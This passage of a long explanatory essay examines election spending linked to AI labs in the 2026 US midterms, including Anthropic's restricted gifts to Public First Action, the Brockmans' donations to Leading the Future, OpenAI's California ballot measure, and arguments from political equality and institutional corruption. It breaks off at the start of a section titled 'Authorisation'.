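# Should AI Labs with Safety Missions Spend Money on Elections?

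## The kinds of election spending and the labs in question

Election spending by AI companies is money that the companies, or their owners and executives, use to influence who wins public office or whether a ballot measure passes. It grew large in the United States during the campaign for the November 2026 congressional midterms. By late September, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups with ties to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, likens the AI industry to oil, pharmaceuticals and cryptocurrency, whose companies also spent money to shape their own regulation. Unlike companies in those industries, two of the leading AI companies say they exist to bring a dangerous technology into the world safely. Critics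 can therefore accuse them of betraying that purpose by spending on elections, and the companies can reply that the purpose is their reason to spend.

### The labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI claim a safety mission, meaning a public commitment to put the safe development of AI ahead of profit when the two conflict. Both are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public good that they will pursue alongside returns to shareholders.

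Anthropic's charter commits it to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "long-term benefit", according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In the first version, from 2021, the aim was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Neither wording includes the word "safe", but Anthropic has used it in looser statements of its mission. When it announced a new trustee, for example, it described its mission as ensuring "a safe transition through transformative AI".

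Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It doesn't rank these, so it gives directors more latitude than instruction. Only shareholders with a holding above a set size can sue over the balance, which leaves the public unable to do so.

Anthropic thought that too weak and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported from the company's stock market filing that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the shareholder vote. The Trust helps to nominate the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor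 at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. A political donation would ordinarily be an everyday decision. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

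OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI's *About* page defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group PBC. When this structure took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the Group because it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

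Anthropic describes the PBC form as permission to weigh the public good, while OpenAI describes it as a duty to advance the mission. During its restructuring, OpenAI made a firmer promise about safety decisions, saying that the new company's charter and governance would require the mission to guide them at all times. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

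The other three labs have no comparable structure. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary for-profit corporations. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil," had no legal force, even when it appeared in the 2004 prospectus. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

### How company money reaches politics

Since 1907, federal law has barred corporations from giving company money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. Most of the kinds of spending below, listed roughly from most to least direct, exist because of that ban.

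| Route | Who may give | How much | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate PAC | Employees (chiefly managers) and shareholders, by choice | $5,000 a year per person; an established PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election | Donors above $200 a year; every gift to a candidate |
| Super PAC | Companies, unions and individuals, but no foreign nationals or federal contractors | No limit | Donors above $200 a year; spending |
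| 501(c)(4) group | Companies and individuals | No limit on gifts; election work may not be the main activity | Spending on election advertising; usually not the donors |
| Issue advertising | Companies, groups and individuals | No limit | Often nothing, except for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate close to a vote |
| Ballot measure committee | Companies, groups and individuals | No limit | Donors and amounts, under state law |
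| Lobbying | The company itself | No limit | Quarterly federal reports of sums, subjects and lobbyists |
| Trade association | Member companies, chiefly through dues | No limit | The association's lobbying total; seldom each member's share |

A corporate PAC carries the company's name, but its money comes from staff and shareholders. The company itself can pay only the PAC's running costs. An established PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 in a normal cycle with a primary and a general election. State elections follow state law, and many states do let companies give directly to candidates, usually up to a cap.

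Two court rulings in 2010 made far larger election spending possible. *Citizens United v. FEC* concerned a conservative non-profit that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations from paying for their own political messages, as long as they act independently of candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if the government cannot cap independent spending, it cannot cap gifts to a group that does nothing else. That ruling removed the $5,000 limit for such groups, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, confirmed the same year that companies could give to them too. These groups are called super PACs. A super PAC can take $10 million from one donor and spend all of it on express advocacy, which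 is advertising that tells people how to vote, but it may not give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with one.

Super PACs have to name their donors. A 501(c)(4) group, a non-profit advocacy organisation named after a section of the tax code, generally does not, but supporting or opposing candidates may not be its primary activity. The Internal Revenue Service has never set a percentage. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that the rule is usually interpreted to mean that political work must stay below half of the group's spending. Because the limit is a proportion, each dollar that one donor gives for public education lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections.

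A 501(c)(4) group may also give money to a super PAC, whose filings then name the group but not its donors. Transformer found a small example in the FEC's records, a $50,000 contribution from the non-profit Public First Action to the Republican super PAC Defending Our Values. Campaign Legal Center and others call such money "dark money".

Issue advertising is advertising about a policy. It can praise or attack a politician by name without counting as express advocacy, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" and can reasonably be read as something other than an appeal for votes. For example, Transformer reports that Public First Action ran advertisements saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Few voters would see much difference between that and a campaign advertisement. Anyone who spends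 more than $10,000 on broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election must report the spending, but advertisements that run only online are exempt from this rule. The tax authorities apply a separate test that considers timing, audience and context as well as wording, so an advertisement can pass one agency's test and fail the other's.

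Ballot measures, in which voters decide on a law themselves, exist only in states and localities. The Supreme Court has allowed companies to spend freely on them since 1978, because there is no candidate to corrupt. Lobbying differs from election spending because it addresses people already in office. A company may pay for it directly from its own funds. Indirect lobbying usually goes through trade associations, which lobby for many companies at once. Some also pay for election advertising, and outsiders can rarely trace a given position or advertisement to a particular member.

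### The contractor ban and the changes of 2026

Federal law places a further restriction on AI labs that sell to the government. Under 52 U.S.C. 30119, a company negotiating or carrying out a federal contract may not contribute, directly or indirectly, to a party, political committee or candidate, or to anyone "for any political purpose or use". The ban covers contributions to super PACs, and the FEC applies it to federal elections only. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million.

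The contractor ban has gaps. A contractor may still run a corporate PAC, and its executives and staff may give their own money. Corporate structure can also matter. In 2014 the FEC dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million gift to a Republican super PAC because a subsidiary held the federal contracts, not the parent company that gave the money. Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred Public First Action from using the company's gift to influence federal elections, but it disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban.

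On 30 June 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC* that political parties may spend without limit in coordination with their candidates (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026; CBS News, *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits*). Rich individuals gained more from the ruling than companies, which gained little directly because they still may not give their own funds to federal candidates. An executive's gift to a party can now pay for advertising that the party and the candidate design together, while super PACs may not design advertising with candidates.

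Enforcement had meanwhile stopped. The FEC needs four commissioners to act, and it had two in October, when CBS News published *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*. The rules remained in force, and a later commission can still pursue old violations, but during the campaign nobody at the agency could open a case. A lab unsure about the contractor ban also could not get a formal opinion. On 7 December, a month after the election, the Senate was about to confirm nominees who would restore the quorum, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

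### Two networks and the preemption dispute

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs and allied organisations that launched in August 2025 with a planned budget of more than $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that its first backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two political strategists run the network: Josh Vlasto, who has worked for senior Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. It supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation and opposes those who, in its view, would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States. It started work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto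 is also a spokesman.

The Public First network formed in response to it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced the effort in November 2025. The central organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, and the network also includes three super PACs: Public First, Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats). The network backs candidates of either party who want stronger AI safeguards. Carson has conceded from the start that it has a fraction of its rival's money, but he argues that it needs less because the public already agrees with it.

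The two sides disagree mainly over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and states had begun to pass their own. In 2025, California and New York both adopted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future wants to replace these state laws with a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. The Public First side does not object to a national standard, but it opposes overriding state laws before Congress has passed something at least as protective.

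The main question is what a federal law must contain before it overrides state AI laws, and successive proposals have differed on this. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation with no federal safety regime in exchange, and the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that by September Senate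 negotiators were discussing a draft that would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange would have placed a legal duty of care on AI companies and given the federal government power to block unsafe models.

The two labs with safety missions took different positions on the ten-year moratorium. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists OpenAI among its supporters, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it. The midterms did not settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive them, though she thought a federal standard had become possible.

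## When political money counts as the lab's own

On the public record, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has used company money to elect anyone, and both companies emphasize this. Critics are unconvinced because leaders of both companies have given large sums to super PACs, and Anthropic itself has given $40 million to the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network.

Four questions bear on whether the public should hold a lab answerable for a political gift as if it had spent the money itself: who paid, who decided where the money went and what it could buy, who benefits, and whom the public takes to be speaking. Either paying or deciding is a good reason to hold a lab answerable, because both are things the lab does. Benefit is weaker evidence, because a law that suits one lab usually suits its competitors too. Public perception can be wrong, but it still matters because a politician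 who believes a rich company is backing an advertising budget will act on that belief. A company that knows of the mistake and doesn't correct it bears some responsibility for the result.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced a second $20 million on 21 July. This is Anthropic's own political money because the company paid it and chose the recipient. Whether it is also election spending depends on the terms. Both were restricted gifts, meaning their terms forbid certain uses. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the money was for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local.

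That is broader than what the company told Transformer in April, when its spokesperson mentioned only federal elections. Perhaps the wider terms always applied to the first gift, and the spokesperson described only the part Transformer had asked about. Neither wording rules out spending on state ballot measures, which have no candidates.

From February to April, outsiders assumed the money was for elections, including Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer itself. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, a CNN report from the week of the first gift, called Public First Action a super PAC. Anthropic's announcement was vague on the point, and neither the company nor the group corrected the coverage. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped the group by making it look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future. That appearance could attract other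 donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support stronger rules. If so, the gift had an electoral effect before anyone had spent it, despite the restriction. That effect is plausible but unproven, because Transformer named no politician who had changed course.

The association continued after the restriction became public. Two months later, in June, Jack Schlossberg, a candidate in a New York congressional primary, told his rival Alex Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026). Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, replied that the fight was between ideologies, not companies. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported the restriction in July, but also listed candidates whom the group's allied committees had backed, including the Republican senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and the Ohio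 Democrat Brian Poindexter.

In its July announcement, Anthropic called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against AI risks and described the gift as a way to make the issue more prominent. That stated purpose still links the gift to elections. A company can try to change what candidates promise without trying to change who wins, but the two are closely related in an election year.

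### What a restricted gift can free

A donor can bar a group from spending its donation on elections, but the donation can still increase how much of other donors' money the group may spend on them. Suppose that election work must stay below half of a 501(c)(4) group's spending, and that other donors have given the group $40 million without conditions. The group may spend just under $20 million on elections. If a company then adds $20 million for public education only, the group can spend $60 million in all, and its limit for election work rises by $10 million to just under $30 million. Any extra election spending would come from the other donors' money.

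In general, if other donors give *U* and the company gives a restricted *R*, the ceiling on election spending is half of *U* + *R*, or *U* if that is smaller. Each restricted dollar allows another fifty cents of election spending until the other donors' money runs out. The table compares a restricted gift with an unrestricted one.

| Other donors' money | Ceiling without the company's gift | Ceiling with a restricted $20 million | Ceiling with an unrestricted $20 million |
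|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Just under $20 million | Just under $30 million | Just under $30 million |
| $10 million | Just under $5 million | $10 million | Just under $15 million |

For the richer group, the restriction makes no difference to the ceiling. It reduces the ceiling only when money from other donors is scarce.

All this assumes that the tax rule sets the limit at half, but Transformer warned that the group might have to stay well below that. If the true limit were a fifth, the restricted $20 million would make room for $4 million instead of $10 million. The example also doesn't show what Public First Action actually did. Its allied super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million by mid-April. Outsiders cannot work out the group's real ceiling. Brad Carson, who leads it, told the New York Times in February that it had raised nearly $50 million, but its spokesperson did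 not tell Transformer how much of that could go to elections. The extra room matters mainly to donors who want to stay unnamed, which Public First Action allows, because anyone else can give to a super PAC, which has no ceiling.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the restriction still limits how the group can use the gift. The company's money may not pay for an advertisement that tells people how to vote, and when Transformer learned of the terms, it concluded that the network was weaker than everyone had thought. Defenders can also argue that almost any gift frees other money, so a rule against gifts that do so would stop a lab from funding any advocacy group that also works on elections. These points have some merit, but a lab that wanted to avoid the problem could fund a 501(c)(3) charity, which may not support candidates at all, or ask the group to leave the gift out when it calculates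 its limit.

Public First Action's advertisement praising Representative Josh Gottheimer is a borderline case. Tax officials might well accept it as education, but Anthropic's wording refers to influence, and praise for a sitting congressman in an election year presumably helps him a little. No public evidence shows whose money paid for the advertisement. Anthropic's money could have paid for it if the gift agreement borrows the tax definition of political activity, but probably not if "influence" has its ordinary meaning. Publishing the agreement's definition would show which meaning applies.

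### OpenAI, Brockman and Lehane

In the week of Anthropic's first gift, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that their company would not do the same. He told Gold that OpenAI was not giving to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI set out its position publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change, but it did not mention 501(c)(4) groups.

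The money that prompted these statements came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) describes federal filings showing that each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. Together they gave half of the $50 million they had pledged to the network. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave far less, with $7,000 going to the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

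The super PACs must name their donors, and their filings support OpenAI's answer about who paid. Transformer's tally of the filings lists the $12.5 million under Brockman's own name. Outsiders cannot check Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) arm, in the same way, and Nathan Leamer, who runs it, has contradicted OpenAI about its funding. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes his text messages. On 3 May he wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the network's two leaders and not with him.

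Leading the Future's spokesperson replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that the two leaders made every decision. OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either. Leamer may have been saying "OpenAI" to mean its president, Brockman. If so, his messages show that a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, but they don't reveal a hidden payment.

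Lehane's role is harder for OpenAI to set aside. He was one of the people who advised on setting up the network in 2025. According to Transformer, people in AI policy believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. OpenAI says the founders consulted Lehane at the start and that he is not involved now. Lehane has said that he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". But political strategy is Lehane's job at OpenAI, so it is difficult to see him as a private citizen when he advises the company's president on a network that will campaign over AI law. Campaign finance filings do not record such advice, and OpenAI left it out of its June statement. The company wrote, in the present tense, that it "does not direct the activities of LTF", which does not address what Lehane did the year before.

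Anthropic also plans to offer political advice, but under its own name, so the source will be clear. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported in October that the company wanted to brief serious candidates of both parties on AI policy before the 2028 election.

Whether OpenAI benefits from Leading the Future is less clear than it was. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, while OpenAI also supported a moratorium on them. In spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a fairly strict Illinois bill, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards. That looks like OpenAI influencing the network, but the network has other large donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and another group their firm backs opposed SB 315. The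 network also kept supporting candidates who oppose strict rules.

Bruce Freed heads the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that presses companies to disclose political spending. He told Fearn that top executives' gifts "can pose a serious risk to a company", and he thinks boards should weigh the harm to the company's reputation when an executive's giving overlaps with its interests. OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the connection in May, and some have given money to the other side. The fairest reading, which OpenAI could have stated in June, is that the $25 million belongs to the Brockmans and that OpenAI, through Lehane, shares responsibility for the network's existence.

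### Dario Amodei's $1 million

Anyone who counts Brockman's gifts as OpenAI's must apply the same rule to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May to Public First, the bipartisan super PAC in the network of the same name, according to Mission Local. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the gift in mid-July.

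Amodei gave a twenty-fifth of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, but his gift is more closely tied to his company. He is Anthropic's chief executive and its best-known voice on regulation. Anthropic had already given money to the same network, whereas Lehane has publicly said that he dislikes some of Leading the Future's tactics. Amodei's money may also be spent on elections, which Anthropic has forbidden for its own gifts. An unfriendly observer could see a division of labour in which the company pays for education and its leader pays for elections. No published evidence shows that anyone planned this, and the ban on political gifts by federal contractors would push any lab with government contracts towards the same pattern. Still, the public is unlikely to distinguish Amodei's money from Anthropic's. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described both networks as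 funded with millions from Anthropic and OpenAI executives, although he also reported the restriction on Anthropic's gifts.

### AnthroPAC and the staff

Anthropic's employees have given more to politics than employees of most companies its size would. By October, Transformer had counted $5.29 million in federally reported donations from people who named Anthropic as their employer. That total includes only donations to recipients with a connection to AI policy.

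| Recipient | What it is | Gifts from Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Bipartisan super PAC | $3.15 million, including Amodei's $1 million |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC supporting Alex Bores | $790,000 |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's corporate PAC | $360,074 |
| Alex Bores | House candidate, New York | $263,000 |
| Defending Our Values; Jobs and Democracy | The Public First network's party super PACs | $205,000 |
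| Scott Wiener | House candidate, California | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | House candidate | $191,863 |
| Four other candidates | House and Senate | $123,100 |

AnthroPAC is the corporate PAC that Anthropic announced in April. Of the well-covered Anthropic-linked efforts, it holds the least money but has the best claim to represent the lab in elections. Staff fund it, but federal rules let a company control its PAC, so a candidate who receives a cheque from it will reasonably take it as Anthropic's support. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that in late May AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 and had not yet chosen any candidates. Transformer expected it to give to both parties. Several co-founders have contributed. Dozens of other employees had each given $2,080 in five instalments, which looks like a monthly payroll deduction set to reach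 about the $5,000 annual maximum.

Anthropic employees also give directly to candidates. By the end of March, they had made 302 such gifts worth more than $880,000, or about $12,500 per donor. By law, a donor can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Campaigns value this money because they can spend it on staff and organising as well as on advertising. Anthropic responded that employees give "as private citizens" and that how they take part is up to them.

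The gifts from Anthropic's employees are part of a pattern of giving by a community whose members work at several labs, with more of them at Anthropic than elsewhere. There are grounds for suspecting the company's involvement, since the gifts are large and go to a handful of candidates who want the sort of regulation Anthropic supports. Two of them, Wiener and Bores, wrote the AI safety laws of California and New York. But if Anthropic's managers were behind the pattern, their competitors' staff should not fit it so well, and OpenAI employees gave to the same two candidates. So did people at research non-profits with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Posts on LessWrong, a forum popular in those circles, urged readers to support particular candidates. Kate Woolverton, a Google DeepMind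 engineer, gave $250,000 to Public First, and it would be odd to call that Google's money.

The case for treating a donation as the lab's own is stronger when the donor manages the company's relations with the people who benefit. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal gifts from him, none to a Republican. Brown has acted as Anthropic's back channel to the White House. His wife began giving to Republicans in April, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. Shultz infers that the couple's new politics are convenient for the company. Timing alone can't prove that, since people do change their minds. But this money has no visible connection to AI safety, and it goes to the party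 whose goodwill Brown needs for his work at Anthropic. The company should therefore explain it more fully than it would need to explain an engineer's cheque to Wiener.

Federal tallies also miss state-level gifts. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports a further $5,300 from Brown to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports a larger sum from employees to state campaigns in Massachusetts, where legislators were considering new AI safety rules.

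### OpenAI's $10 million in California

OpenAI has put company money into an election campaign for a ballot measure, not a candidate. In late 2025 it proposed a California measure on children's use of chatbots, competing with one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. The two groups merged their proposals on 9 January. The joint measure would have required companies to check users' ages and banned advertising targeted at children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

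California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), lists the largest donors to such efforts. FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* shows that OpenAI OpCo, LLC, gave $10 million to a committee supporting the "AI Companion Chatbot" measure, and it lists no other major donor. The measure never qualified for the ballot. In a February statement, two advocacy groups, Encode and Fairplay, welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop it (Fairplay, 2026). The FPPC list covers contributions but not spending, so it is unclear how much of the money the committee used.

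OpenAI had a direct interest in this measure. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC asked the company to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. A law that shields a defendant from lawsuits benefits it far more specifically than a general policy of light regulation would. However, Common Sense Media had wanted tougher rules and still agreed to the joint text.

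Some of the people the campaign approached in California did not know that OpenAI was behind it. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, drawing on press reports, describes a committee with OpenAI as its sole funder and a pledge of $10 million, apparently the same money. Early emails to child safety organisations did not mention OpenAI's role, and at least two groups withdrew when they learned of it. Outsiders had made the opposite mistake about Anthropic's first gift, crediting the company with election money it had not given.

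This fits Lehane's stated wish to keep control, since a sole funder has a lot of it. It fits less well with OpenAI's promise, in a June statement, to make its case "transparently, and in our own name", though the statement did not mention ballot measures. OpenAI's claim to have given nothing to "political candidates or campaigns" is true only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns.

### What the $180 million total counts

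The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million also depends on choices about attribution. The Center added gifts from companies and individuals and called the whole sum part of an "open effort to elect candidates". It names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the givers, although OpenAI denies giving to super PACs. If the total includes Anthropic's $40 million, as seems likely, about a fifth of it came with a ban on election use.

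The total also covers only groups with ties to the AI industry, so it leaves out the Brockmans' $25 million for MAGA Inc. It also leaves out the at least $276 million, cited by Shultz, that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has given since July to help Republicans. The Center's figure is a useful measure of how much the industry has put into AI politics, but a poor guide to the conduct of any one lab. The two labs with safety missions themselves paid $50 million. Anthropic gave $40 million, with its restriction, and OpenAI gave $10 million for a measure that never reached the voters.

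## Is it legitimate for a lab to try to influence who is elected?

US law allows companies to spend a good deal on elections, but legal spending can still be wrong. The First Amendment limits what the government may punish, and it protects plenty of conduct that a decent person would avoid. Whether a lab's spending is morally legitimate depends on whether people who dislike its cause also have a fair complaint about its method.

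Moral critics can object to political spending for reasons that legislators in the United States cannot use to limit it. American courts have let governments limit political contributions to prevent corruption, but, as New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) points out, they have struck down limits meant to make citizens more equal. According to Social Science Space's *The Ethics of Corporate Political Spending* (2013), Miguel Alzola, a business ethicist at Fordham University, thinks the rules on lobbying and campaign finance conflict with political equality and consent, so companies that take advantage of them help to undermine democracy. If he is right, a lab cannot defend a contribution by showing that it was lawful. Showing that its candidates governed well would not help either, because his objection does not rest on consequences.

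Critics of corporate election spending have four main arguments, and a lab could answer one of them and still fail another.

### Political equality

The political philosophers Thomas Christiano and Joshua Cohen think that democracy requires more than one vote each. Christiano argues that citizens should have equal resources for influencing collective decisions, and Cohen that they should have equal opportunities for political influence. Applied to an AI lab, their view leads to this argument:

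1. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence who governs them.
2. Election spending by a lab gives the few people who control it far greater opportunities than other citizens have.
3. Those opportunities come from wealth, and wealth does not entitle anyone to a larger say.
4. Therefore, a lab that spends on elections treats other citizens unfairly.

Estlund (2000) rejects strict equality of influence as a goal, arguing that a society should arrange its politics to produce good decisions and that strict equality can get in the way. If rich people contribute information and arguments that nobody else would supply, limiting them to the same influence as everyone else could leave all voters worse informed. But Estlund grants that great inequality does harm. The $12.5 million that Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future is almost 1,800 times the $7,000 limit on a citizen's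 gifts to a candidate. Someone who accepts a good deal of inequality for the sake of better debate can still object to a gap that large.

The argument concerns opportunities, so it applies even if voters ignore a donor's advertisements and the money brings no influence. A donor who tries to sway an election and fails has still had a chance that others lacked. Money can also matter before anyone votes. Campaign Legal Center notes that a super PAC's presence or absence can determine who is able to mount a viable campaign.

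Wealth is not the only source of unequal political influence. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told an interviewer for Santa Clara University that unions, non-profits, rich individuals and media companies shape elections in much the same way as business corporations. *Public Choice and Political Equality* adds that political inequality would remain a serious problem even if everyone were equally rich. Both points are reasonable, but other inequalities don't make the influence of wealth fair. Labs also differ from campaigning groups, which people join partly because they like what the group stands for. Anthropic and OpenAI got their money from investors who wanted a return and customers who wanted a chatbot or a coding assistant, so the size of a lab's budget is no evidence of how many citizens share its views on AI law.

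The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* observes that the equality argument applies to powerful interest groups and rich individuals as much as to corporations. A consistent egalitarian must therefore object to Dario Amodei's $1 million and to the $250,000 from a Google DeepMind engineer, whether or not a lab had any part in them. Because the argument is about the scale of spending, it gives little reason to object to a $5,000 cheque from a corporate PAC.

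### Dependence

Bribery requires a deal. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in the 1990s that a legislature can also suffer "institutional corruption", in which members gain politically instead of personally from connections that tend to damage the democratic process. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, developed the idea with fundraising for Congress in mind. Members of Congress should depend on the people alone, he argued, but they also depend on the far smaller number who fund campaigns, and they adjust to what those funders want without anyone having to ask. For a lab, the argument is:

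1. Elected officials should depend on the voters alone.
2. Officials who need large sums to keep their seats come to depend on people who can supply that money or spend it against them.
3. A lab that spends heavily on elections becomes one of those funders.
4. Therefore, the lab weakens officials' accountability to voters, even if nobody makes a deal.

Officials properly listen to many people besides voters, including scientists and foreign allies. This is compatible with Lessig's ideal because listening to people doesn't in itself make an official dependent on them. A senator can ignore a scientist's advice, for example, without facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

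In *Citizens United*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that independent spending does not give rise to corruption, because it is not arranged with the candidate. That addresses bribery but not dependence, since a politician can fear a group she has never spoken to after seeing it spend against someone else. In 2024 an affiliate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, spent more than $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a longtime critic of the industry, according to a Politico article reposted by Viral Trends Report as *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026).

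A more serious, empirical objection comes from Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues, who argued in 2003 that political giving is mostly a form of consumption, in which donors enjoy taking part and expect no return. Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, accepts that some of the worry about donors is misplaced if this is right, but also cites later work that treats gifts as investments. The consumption theory fits an engineer's gift to Scott Wiener better than a network set up to reward supporters of a policy and defeat its opponents.

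A lab can also say that it helps only candidates who already agree with it, so nobody changes a position to please it. That differs from buying votes, but only until the winner has to run again. A representative who agreed with a lab in 2026 about publishing safety plans may disagree with it in 2028 about liability. She may then hesitate to oppose the lab, because she knows it helped pay for her first campaign and could fund her next opponent.

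### Authorisation

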